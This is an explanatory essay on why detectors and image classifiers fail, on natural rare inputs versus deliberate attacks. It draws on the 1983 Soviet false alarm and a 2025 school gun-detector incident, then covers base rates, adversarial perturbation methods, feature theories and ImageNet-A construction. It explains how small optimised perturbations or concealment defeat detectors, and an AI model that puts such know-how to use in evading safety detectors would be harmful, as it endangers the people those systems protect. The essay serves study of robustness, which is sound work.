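# Natural Rare Events and Adversarial Inputs as Causes of Catastrophic Misclassification

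## What separates a freak input from an attack

A detector is a system that uses sensor data or other input to decide whether something is present. Smoke alarms are detectors, and so are programs that look for tumours in scans, pedestrians in front of a car or missiles leaving their silos. A detector can raise a false alarm, reporting something that is not there, or it can miss something that is. When the stakes are high enough, a single error of either kind can be catastrophic. The two main sources of such errors are natural inputs that nobody foresaw and inputs that someone built or chose to fool the detector. Many present-day detectors are classifiers, programs that have learned from examples to sort inputs into categories, and both kinds of input can make them fail. The distinction matters because a test that gives good evidence about accidents may give almost none about attacks.

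### Two false alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre south of Moscow for Oko, the satellite system that watched American missile fields. Oko had entered service only the previous December. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, its algorithm first reported one missile launch and a few minutes later several, enough for a "missile attack" warning, which the system automatically sent to the next command centre. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But the operators could also see the picture from the sensors, which did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported a false alarm.

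Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what the satellite had seen. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 km above northern Europe. A straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have continued to the sun. They guess that high clouds over Montana reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensors, where it resembled the glow of a rocket's exhaust. The count of launches rose to five as one cloud after another lit up.

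The designers had allowed for sunlight by placing the satellites to view the missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the earth's disc. Forden and colleagues explain that a rising missile seen from there shows up against black space, and that sunlight reflected from below has to cross a long stretch of air, which absorbs most of it. But near the autumn equinox, with clouds high enough to sit above much of that air, this arrangement made the glare worse. The alarm therefore came from a known hazard, under conditions that the protection did not cover.

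A high-level commission investigated and reported to the defence minister. According to a 1993 article in a Russian military-history journal, it found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. This is consistent with the cloud explanation but does not confirm it. Podvig warns that there is almost no documentary evidence on Soviet accidents.

The Petrov episode may have been less dangerous than the popular story, in which he saved the world, suggests. Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 article that called it "all but disastrous", now thinks the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no sign that anyone there considered acting on this one. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. On a warning alone, the most the leadership could do was issue a "preliminary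 command", which opens the channels for a launch order but does not give one. This argument is persuasive, though part of it rests on an absence of evidence in a very thin archive. It also concerns the procedures around the detector and doesn't change the fact that the detector was wrong.

Forty-two years later, a commercial product made the same general kind of error. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches footage from existing security cameras for objects resembling firearms. On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who was eating a packet of Doritos while waiting for a lift home after football practice. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the alert and passed it on.

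Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. AFRO, a Baltimore newspaper, reported that police handcuffed Allen at gunpoint.

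Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the incident, and The Baltimore Banner quotes its report. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators wrote that zooming in this way on a phone could lead a user to overlook the cancellation, which the principal noticed only after speaking to the police. They recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, using the company's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. They also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", since it does not use race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disputes this conclusion. The investigators' reasoning does not rule out bias, because a program that never receives race as an input can still err more often on some groups than on others. Only error rates by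 group would show whether this one does.

Accounts of what caused the alert differ. The inspector general wrote that the perceived threat lay in "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", with an item sticking out slightly beyond the fingers near the hip, and that the system had not reacted to the crisp packet as such. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet, along with other problems in the image. Both may be right. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the inspector general's finding as a combination of hand movement, the object's position and its reflective surface. The difference matters for preventing similar alerts, because new training images of shiny packets would do little to correct an error caused by the pose.

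Allen and three other teenagers sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. *Omnilert*, a web page on the case by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, lists the defendants as the company, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. The complaint alleges that officers ordered all four to their knees at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them. It also accuses Omnilert of negligence. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students". The students want damages and an order barring the county from using such software until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. Omnilert has maintained that the system worked as designed, by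 detecting a possible threat and sending it to humans for review.

Nobody had tried to deceive either system, and people recognised both errors within minutes. At Serpukhov-15 the correction went up the same chain of command as the alarm, but at Kenwood the principal acted on an alert that colleagues had already withdrawn.

### Terms for accidents and terms for attacks

The training distribution is the mix of inputs that a learned detector's training examples came from, including how common each kind of input was. Distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the inputs the detector receives in use. It occurs, for example, when a gun detector trained on bright indoor footage is used in a car park at night.

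Some errors occur without any shift in the distribution of inputs. The long tail consists of the many situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of what a system meets. If there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation and each turns up once in a million inputs, then one input in a hundred is rare in some way, but a training set of ordinary size will contain no example of most kinds. Sunlit clouds that line up with a missile field and a satellite near the equinox are one example. One remedy is to collect examples over time. Forden and colleagues noted that by 2000 the Russians had changed the hardware and software to filter out reflections from such clouds, and had more than 15 years of recorded natural phenomena to design with. A natural rare-event artifact is an unusual input that arises without any intention to deceive and that the detector gets wrong.

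An adversarial input is one that someone builds or selects to make the detector err. To say anything definite about such inputs, an analyst needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. For a school gun detector, one threat model might describe a person who knows where the cameras are, wants it to miss a gun, and can choose a coat and a route but cannot touch the software. Another might describe a prankster who wants a false alarm. The two could require quite different defences, so a claim that a detector is "secure" has no clear meaning unless it specifies the attacker.

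### Average-case and worst-case error

Someone worried about accidents wants to know the probability of error over inputs as they occur. Write D for the distribution of inputs in use, f(x) for the detector's answer to an input x, and y(x) for the correct answer. The average-case error is

P( f(x) ≠ y(x) ), with x drawn from D.

An average error rate weights each input by how often it occurs, so misclassifying a once-in-a-century event barely changes it.

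An attacker chooses inputs from the set S of inputs they can produce under the threat model, rather than drawing them from D. Worst-case error depends only on whether S contains any x for which f(x) ≠ y(x), not on how often such inputs occur. One such input is enough for an attack to succeed, provided the attacker can find it.

A classifier that rarely fails by chance can still fail every time someone attacks it. Suppose a scanner at a stadium gate reduces every bag to a six-digit code and decides from the code alone whether the bag holds a weapon. The scanner is right about all but one of the million possible codes. The exception, 402913, corresponds to a particular way of packing a knife, and the scanner passes it as harmless. If visitors' bags are spread evenly over the codes, the average-case error is one in a million, and at a thousand bags a day the scanner will make a mistake about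 once every three years. A person who knows the code and can pack a bag to match gets a knife through on every visit.

Small changes in the threat model can greatly change the result. An attacker who does not know the bad code would need about 500,000 tries on average to find it. That is impractical at the gate, but a computer running a copy of the scanner's software might do it in an afternoon. An attacker who can alter only the last two digits of the code of a bag that somebody else has packed can reach 100 codes per bag. The bad code is among them only if the first four digits already match, which is true of one bag in 10,000. Researchers often report a hybrid figure of this sort, the fraction of naturally occurring inputs on which an attacker could cause an error with a fixed amount of alteration. The same flaw can thus mean certain success, a long search or one chance in 10,000, depending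 on the attacker, and nobody could work out which from the average error rate.

A system can also have a high average-case error that a particular attacker can't exploit. A camera that is useless in fog may have a high average-case error at a foggy port, but an intruder who can change only their clothes gains nothing from that on a clear day. If the intruder can also choose the day, they can exploit the weakness by waiting for fog.

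### How an input was selected, not how it looks

The fog in that case is natural, but the intruder who waits for it has still carried out an attack. Whether an input is adversarial depends on how it came to be in front of the detector, not on how it looks or how much human work went into it.

In January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Its last two stages happened to match the height, speed and spacing of a Trident missile and its discarded first stage, and Forden and colleagues concluded that Russia's low-resolution radars could not have distinguished the two. By all indications, the warning system raised an alarm. Norway had given notice of the launch, but Podvig thinks the radar operators most likely never received it. The rocket was a natural rare-event artifact, even though engineers had built it, because nobody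 meant to deceive anyone. If a government had fired the same rocket along the same path to see how Russian crews would react to a false alarm, the radar echoes would have been identical, but the input would have been adversarial.

An input can be fabricated without being an attack. In November 1979, a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet first strike accidentally got into a live computer at the American command centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, and missile crews received a warning that a strike was coming. The tape's makers had designed it to look like a real strike, but not to fool the warning system.

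Some inputs are mixed cases because somebody chose them but nobody altered them. An attacker can search ordinary photographs for one that a content filter misclassifies, then upload it. A prankster who has read about Kenwood can hold a similar packet at the same angle in front of a similar camera. Once the details of a freak failure are public, any attacker who can reproduce the conditions can cause it deliberately, so it may happen more often than it would by chance.

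Researchers also select inputs, for reasons unrelated to attack. A natural adversarial example is an unmodified real image that was kept for a test set because a chosen classifier gets it wrong. ImageNet-A is the best-known collection. The error rate on such a set is not the probability of error in ordinary use, because the researchers discarded the images that the classifier got right. It also doesn't measure what a given attacker could do, because it depends on which pictures the researchers happened to search. Each image does show that the classifier gets at least one real photograph wrong. If the threat model lets the attacker submit any real photograph, one such image is enough to show that an attack on that classifier can succeed.

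### Base rates

High-stakes detectors usually look for very rare events, so most of their alarms can be false even when the detectors are very accurate. Suppose a hypothetical gun detector, much better than we could reasonably expect, catches 99 percent of the guns that come into view and raises an alarm on only one harmless scene in a thousand. If one scene in a million contains a gun, then ten million scenes include ten guns, of which the detector catches about 9.9. The other 9,999,990 scenes produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

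The general rule is Bayes' theorem. With p for the base rate (the share of scenes that contain a gun), s for the share of guns that the detector catches and a for the share of harmless scenes that set it off,

P(gun | alarm) = s·p / ( s·p + a·(1 − p) ).

Catching every gun instead of 99 percent of them would barely change the result, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. To make an alarm as likely to be real as not, the engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate a from one in a thousand to about one in a million, the base rate. Human review helps, but if reviewers throw out 99 percent of the false alarms and keep 99 percent of the real ones, still only about one in eleven of the remaining alarms is real.

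With this in mind, the Baltimore County figures are less startling and less informative than either side might like. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software had flagged. Of the alerts that went on to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. The lawsuit uses this figure to claim that more than 99 percent of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so an alert could be justified even if it didn't require a police call. If both of the inspector general's figures cover the same period, fewer than four in every 10,000 initial flags ended in such a call. It is also easy to confuse the share of alarms that are false with the share of harmless scenes that cause an alarm.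 In the invented example, the first is 99.9 percent and the second is 0.1 percent, for the same detector on the same day.

The complaint also alleges that the software put the probability of a firearm at Kenwood at 90 percent. If the system's scores were accurate probabilities, about nine in ten alerts with that score would have involved a gun. The inspector general's count makes this doubtful but doesn't disprove it, because the count includes alerts of every score. A score that was accurate on training images in which guns were common will be far too high in a school where guns are almost never present.

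These figures also don't show how many guns the system missed. Evidence of misses has to come from cases such as the shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. An injured student alleges in a lawsuit that Omnilert's software was running but did not identify the gunman's pistol before the first shots. The student blames limits that the company had not adequately disclosed, including camera placement, lighting and distance. No court has established these claims.

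In 1983 Petrov had a few minutes to judge the alarm, and he made what was in effect a base-rate argument. By Podvig's account, he thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense autumn (a low p). He knew that the system was new and gave false alarms (a high a). He also reasoned that a real American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, so this signal was improbable even if war had come. The argument is excellent when the cause is sunlight on clouds, but it would have been less safe against an enemy who knew that Soviet officers reasoned this way, because that enemy could have chosen to begin with five missiles.

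The gun detector calculation has the same weakness. It treats s and a as fixed properties of the machine, but they are fixed only as long as nobody is choosing the inputs. Suppose the people carrying those ten guns learn to keep them out of the camera's view. The share of guns detected falls from 99 percent to zero, but the number of alarms falls only from about 10,010 to about 10,000. That change is much smaller than the ordinary variation between batches of ten million scenes, so staff who watched only the alarms could not notice it.

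## Why classifiers fail on tiny perturbations and on strange real scenes

The gun carriers in that calculation beat the detector by hiding the gun. An attacker with enough access to the system could also leave the gun in plain sight and alter the picture by amounts too small for a person to notice. An adversarial perturbation is a small change of this kind, found by optimisation, that changes the classifier's output. Whether errors caused by sunlight on high clouds are a different problem depends on why classifiers make each kind of error.

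### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the image by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Here each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Suppose a linear gun detector reports a gun whenever the total is above zero, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a gun scores 3.

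An attacker now changes every number by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, lowering the numbers with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00004, but together they lower it by 5.9, from 3 to −2.9. The detector now reports no gun, although the picture looks the same as before.

Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, because most of them cancel. Their typical total is one contribution multiplied by about 388, the square root of 150,528, rather than by 150,528 itself. That comes to 0.015 points. Taking 3 points off by chance would require a fluctuation of nearly 200 standard deviations, so slight camera noise will never cause the error that the attacker causes.

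Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that if an attacker can change each of n numbers by ε, and the weights have an average size of m, the score can move by ε·m·n. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent on ordinary digits to 99 percent after an attack that shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range. People can still read the digits easily after this large shift because each pixel is essentially either ink or paper.

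Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for tiny perturbations to fool them, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the network's error changes as each number in the image changes, then moves every number one small step in the direction that increases the error. A step about the size of the smallest change an 8-bit image can record was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

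*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes that the number of dimensions causes adversarial examples. It argues that they exist, in any dimension, when the classifier's boundary lies close to the data. Its example uses images made of only two numbers, where infinitely many straight lines separate two classes perfectly. Some of those lines pass close to the images and others don't, so equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in how small a change makes them misclassify an image.

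The two positions are compatible, because high dimension makes it easy for an invisible change to cross the boundary, but only if the boundary is near. The distance from an image to a linear boundary is its score divided by the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) accordingly gives the condition for small adversarial perturbations: the score must be small compared with that length. In the gun example the weights have a length of 3.88, so the photograph is 0.77 from the boundary. Spread over 150,528 numbers, that is an invisible change of 0.002 in each. If the same photograph scored 300, the attacker would have to change each number by 0.2, and the damage would be obvious.

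### From random errors to worst-case errors

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula relating a classifier's error rate on noisy copies of an image to the distance from the image to the nearest error an attacker could find. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each number in the image is changed by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The formula assumes that this noise does not change the correct answer.

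For a linear classifier, only the part of the noise that points along the weights matters. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. If the classifier gets 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary must sit where the outermost 1 percent of the bell curve begins, which is 2.33σ from the clean image. In general, with μ for the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, the distance to the nearest error is

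d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For any μ below one half this point is negative, hence the minus sign.

A neural network's boundary can curve, so this formula need not hold for the distance from the clean image. A 1975 theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives a version for the noisy copies that holds for any classifier. At least half of the copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, because errors with a given total probability are as far as possible from the typical noisy copy when they fill one side of a flat boundary.

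For an image of ordinary size, with 150,528 numbers, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ typically has a length of 388σ. A noisy copy therefore usually lies about that far from the original, while the nearest misclassified image is much closer.

| Error rate in noise | An error lies within | How many times shorter than the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ | 167 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7σ | 104 |
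| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8σ | 82 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 6.0σ | 65 |

Cutting the random error rate ten-thousandfold, from one in a hundred to one in a million, only about doubles the upper bound on the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error. The nearest error may be much closer than the bound. Ford and colleagues calculated that even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below one in 10¹⁵ for the bound to reach 5, and a change of that length is almost impossible to see in large photographs.

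They then checked how well real networks fit this picture. The networks classified either CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, or ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Some had ordinary training, some had trained on noisy images, and one had adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed at each step to maximise the model's error. For each test image, the researchers found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 percent of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly makes small changes to increase the model's error while keeping the total change within a set limit. Most images fell close to the line that the linear formula predicts. The network with adversarial training departed from the line most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

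The formula can predict the distance to one particular error well, but this offers little protection because a different error may be much closer. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network mistook 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could produce any wrong label made the network report an indri, a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

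The theorem applies to noisy images, so the experiment used 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and measured how far each copy was from an error. All five networks came close to the theorem's upper limit on this distance. To move their errors much further from noisy images, networks like these would have to make fewer errors in noise, which is hard. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with a noise level of 0.15 classified 99.9 percent of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5 percent of noisy test images.

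Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had already failed against better attacks, and found that none of them improved accuracy in noise either. They suggest noise as an easy check on any new defence. The check is useful but can be wrong in either direction, as their own exception shows. A network with adversarial training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, resisted small perturbations of clean images but classified only 78 percent of noisy images correctly, compared with 97 percent for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, a highly nonlinear operation that removes small changes.

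### Where the link stops

This argument concerns noise that is independent in every pixel and centred on an image the classifier normally gets right, whereas glare, fog, an unknown object or a strange pose changes many pixels together.

Suppose that fog halves the contrast of a picture whose pixels typically differ from mid-grey by 0.2. Each pixel moves by about 0.1, so the total change has a length of about 0.1 × 388, or 38.8. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has about the same length. But fog moves the picture the whole distance in one particular direction, and noise would have to deviate by 388 standard deviations to move it that far in that direction. Testing in noise will never sample anything like this, so measuring the error rate in noise, even to six decimal places, wouldn't show how the detector would behave in fog.

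On a benchmark of artificial corruptions such as blur, snow and pixelation, both adversarial training and training on mild noise raised the average accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks, but both lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy was 85.7 percent for the ordinary network, 55.3 percent for the one with adversarial training and 19.4 percent for the one trained on mild noise. In the heaviest fog, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 76.6 to 44.2 percent. Anyone who had tested these networks only in noise would have wrongly concluded that they were safer than the ordinary one.

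One result doesn't fit neatly under either tiny perturbations or strange scenes. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on two versions of severely noisy photographs. For one version, the noise was added directly in the computer's memory. The other came from published files that had gone through JPEG compression. People can hardly tell the two versions apart, but the network classified 57 percent of the uncompressed images correctly and only 10 percent of the compressed ones. It recognised a space shuttle with 99 percent confidence in one uncompressed image, but labelled the compressed version a submarine. The harmful change came from using a common file format, and nobody had searched for it.

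### The causes of natural failures

Natural failures have several causes that call for different remedies, and noise around a familiar image represents none of them well.

Some failures come from the physics of the sensor, when something real and harmless produces a signal like the target's. The sunlit clouds of 1983 are the clearest case. Unusually, engineers can sometimes predict these failures from orbits, angles and wavelengths, as the Soviet designers partly did.

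Other failures come from rare combinations of familiar things. At Kenwood High School, the hand, the crisp packet and the evening light were all ordinary, and apparently only a particular combination of them looked like a gun. Testing each object separately might not have caught this, because each could have passed. The number of combinations also grows so fast that testers can try only a tiny share of them. For example, 100 objects, 50 poses and 20 kinds of lighting give 100,000 combinations.

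A detector can also receive input from a kind of object it has no category for. If its only categories are "missile" and "not a missile", it must assign every object to one of the two. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 comes close to this case because it flew like a missile but was not one. Image classifiers have the same problem with photographs of objects outside their categories, which they may assign to the nearest category available.

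Finally, an equipment fault, such as a dead patch on a sensor or a failing cable, can change the input while the scene stays the same. An operating mistake had the same effect at Cheyenne Mountain in 1979, when a training tape reached a live computer and the screens showed an "attack" unconnected with anything in the sky. Self-tests and comparison with other sensors can expose such faults without any information about the scene, but they can't expose the other causes. Petrov's crew checked their equipment and software and found no fault, because the false alarm didn't come from a breakdown.

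These causes can combine, as in 1983, when a rare set of conditions made light from clouds look like a missile launch. To judge whether the cases share a cause, it helps to ask whether each detector's input contained enough information for the right answer. At Serpukhov-15 it apparently did, because operators looking at the picture saw no launch. It also did at Kenwood, where people recognised the error from the images. In 1995 it did not, because the radars could not have told the Norwegian rocket from a Trident, and no improvement to the software behind them would have helped. Researchers who study adversarial perturbations assume that the information is still there and that a person would still give the right answer, so their theories could explain Kenwood but not the Norwegian rocket.

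### Brittle cues that really work

The most influential of these theories holds that classifiers go wrong because they use real patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Write y for the correct label, either +1 or −1, and δ for a perturbation that the attacker is allowed to make. A feature is useful if

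E[ y·f(x) ] > 0,

which means that on average it points towards the correct label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but small perturbations can make it indicate the wrong class. One example might be a faint texture that happens to go with one kind of animal's fur. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over such a texture.

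To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They took a picture of a dog, for example, chose another category at random, such as cat, and perturbed the picture slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although any person would still see a dog. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unmodified images. It correctly classified 63.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would give 10 percent, and 87.9 percent of images in a reduced version of ImageNet. The perturbations toward "cat" must therefore have contained something that is also present in pictures of real cats.

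In a harsher version, every category had a fixed false label, so all the dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. The visible features of a dog then consistently matched the wrong label, and a network that relied on them would have done worse than chance on the test. The new networks still scored 43.7 and 64.4 percent.

The theory also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Networks that learn from similar data pick up similar brittle cues. In the experiments, perturbations made for the original network most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the falsely labelled images.

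Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and later work has found many that don't. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points and checked whether perturbations made for the original network also changed the copies' answers. A perturbation that exploits a real pattern in the data should affect all of the networks, so one that affects only the original exploits a weakness specific to that network, which they call an adversarial bug.

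The mixture depended on the strength of the attack. When the attacker could change each value by only 1/255, 64 percent of the successful perturbations moved the copies' answers less than a tenth as far as a genuine change of category would have. At 8/255, only 0.2 percent did. Bugs were also fragile. When the researchers applied the random crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training, it returned to the correct answer for about 86 percent of the perturbations made specifically to affect only one network. Ordinary perturbations still worked 95 percent of the time after the same changes. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the false-label experiment using only bugs, the new networks performed at about chance level.

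The opposite experiment is also disputed. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network withstood attacks of 3/255 on 42.2 percent of images, against 3.7 percent for a network trained on the originals. At 8/255, it withstood attacks on only 2.0 percent, against 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, treats this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a robust classifier. But Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at that strength again used non-robust features, which the network had apparently rebuilt from the cleaned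 images. If they are right, cleaning the data is not enough to remove the problem.

### Too many features in too little space

A rival account puts the trouble in how a network stores its features. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them. The features then can't all have directions at right angles to one another, so activating one of them slightly activates others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length one, the network's reading of feature j is

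aⱼ + Σ aᵢ·(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

This sum is called interference. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. The network can also learn to ignore readings below some threshold.

Suppose that a "gun" feature overlaps with 200 others by 0.05 each, and that gun readings below 0.5 have no effect. An ordinary scene that fully activates three of the 200 adds at most 0.15 to the gun reading, which is below the threshold. An attacker who nudges all 200 by 0.1, each in the direction that raises the gun reading, adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.0 and sets off an alarm. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear classifier, with the network's internal features in place of pixels.

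Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. As the features became sparser, the networks packed more of them in, and their vulnerability to attack generally rose. Adversarial training reduced both the packing and the vulnerability. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, attacked images activated up to 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. Gorton and Lewis also explain the experiment with false labels by proposing that networks can learn useful information from the perturbations because these are made of parts of other useful features. But they could not vary the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so the causal evidence comes from the toy networks.

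Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to a causal test. In small linear networks, the perturbations that attacks found were almost identical to those calculated from the overlaps between features. When the middle layer was wide enough to give each class its own direction, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They then trained vision transformers, a type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted the pattern of the attacks well (a correlation of 0.89), but when it had ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

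Evidence from adversarial training is mixed. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, training against attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features real networks used and found that adversarial training sometimes increased the number, especially when the task was easy and the network large. Both their estimate and the ResNet18 evidence depend on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that are trained to recover hidden features but can distort them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider the link established in controlled examples but its importance in ordinary deep networks unresolved, which seems fair.

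The two accounts may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, so it had fewer features to represent. This shows how the accounts could fit together, but the design makes the result unsurprising. The attacker could change each input by up to a tenth of the average input's length, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. By a rough calculation, this limit was several times larger than the greatest value a weak feature could take, so no network could have protected those features.

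### What each account predicts about a shared cause

If non-robust features are to blame, natural failures and attacks should partly overlap. A non-robust cue is a real regularity of the training images, but it may not survive a new camera, season or compression setting. Distribution shift can accidentally reverse the same cue that an attacker reverses deliberately. The collapse on JPEG images fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Such cues may also mislead networks without any shift. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 4.3 to 5.0 percent of unmodified ImageNet test images that standard networks got wrong and adversarially trained networks got right, and attributes these errors to misleading non-robust cues. Reducing a detector's reliance on such cues should then help with both kinds of failure, provided that the strange scene still contains more robust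 evidence for the right answer.

Superposition predicts less overlap. Stevinson and colleagues note that attacks activate features in combinations that natural images do not produce. In the gun example, 200 nudges of 0.1 with random signs would typically shift the reading by about 0.07, compared with 1.0 when an attacker chooses the signs, so a cluttered scene is unlikely to have the same effect by chance. Results from their transformers are consistent with this. As Shi and colleagues report, accuracy on corrupted images rose and fell with ordinary accuracy as the narrow layer changed width, while accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat. The flat accuracy under attack is also hard to explain by superposition, because interference fell as the layer widened, which should have improved robustness. Stevinson and colleagues explain such cases by proposing that an attack uses whichever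 weakness needs the smallest change, so removing one weakness may only expose the next.

Adversarial bugs should have the least in common with natural failures, because a real scene would have to hit a blind spot of one particular network by accident. Even then, if bugs in video are as fragile as those in Crawford and colleagues' tests, a slight camera movement would usually restore the right answer a moment later. The overlap between adversarial and natural failures would then depend on the attacker's strength. Very weak attacks mostly exploit bugs, which seldom matter without an attacker, while stronger attacks mostly exploit cues that a change of weather or camera could also disrupt.

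## How test sets of hard and rare natural inputs are built

Testing how a detector handles strange natural scenes requires a collection of them, and choosing inputs at random is a slow way to build one. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at Waymo, the robotaxi company. Only about 0.03 percent of those miles contained situations that Waymo's reviewers accepted as rare and challenging. At that rate, a person would have to watch about 12 million randomly chosen clips to find 4,021 such situations, the number in Waymo's published dataset.

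Builders of test sets therefore use shortcuts. One is to run a large pool of inputs through an existing model and keep those it gets wrong. Another is to keep inputs that rarely occur, whether or not any model fails on them. Both give a hard test, but a score on either is easy to mistake for a failure rate.

### Keeping what a classifier gets wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used the first shortcut to build ImageNet-A, which they describe in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They began by choosing 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They wanted every confusion to be a serious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, so they avoided very similar categories like the Norwich terrier and the Norfolk terrier. They also left out categories that overlap (bee and honeycomb), often serve as a backdrop (valley) or had changed a lot since 2012 (iPod).

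They then downloaded photographs of each category from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where users post and identify wildlife. They filtered these with two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. One had extra training on the 200 categories, and the other was trained on all 1,000, though the researchers used only its scores for the 200. The networks classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if any crop was classified correctly or if either network gave the correct category more than 15 percent confidence.

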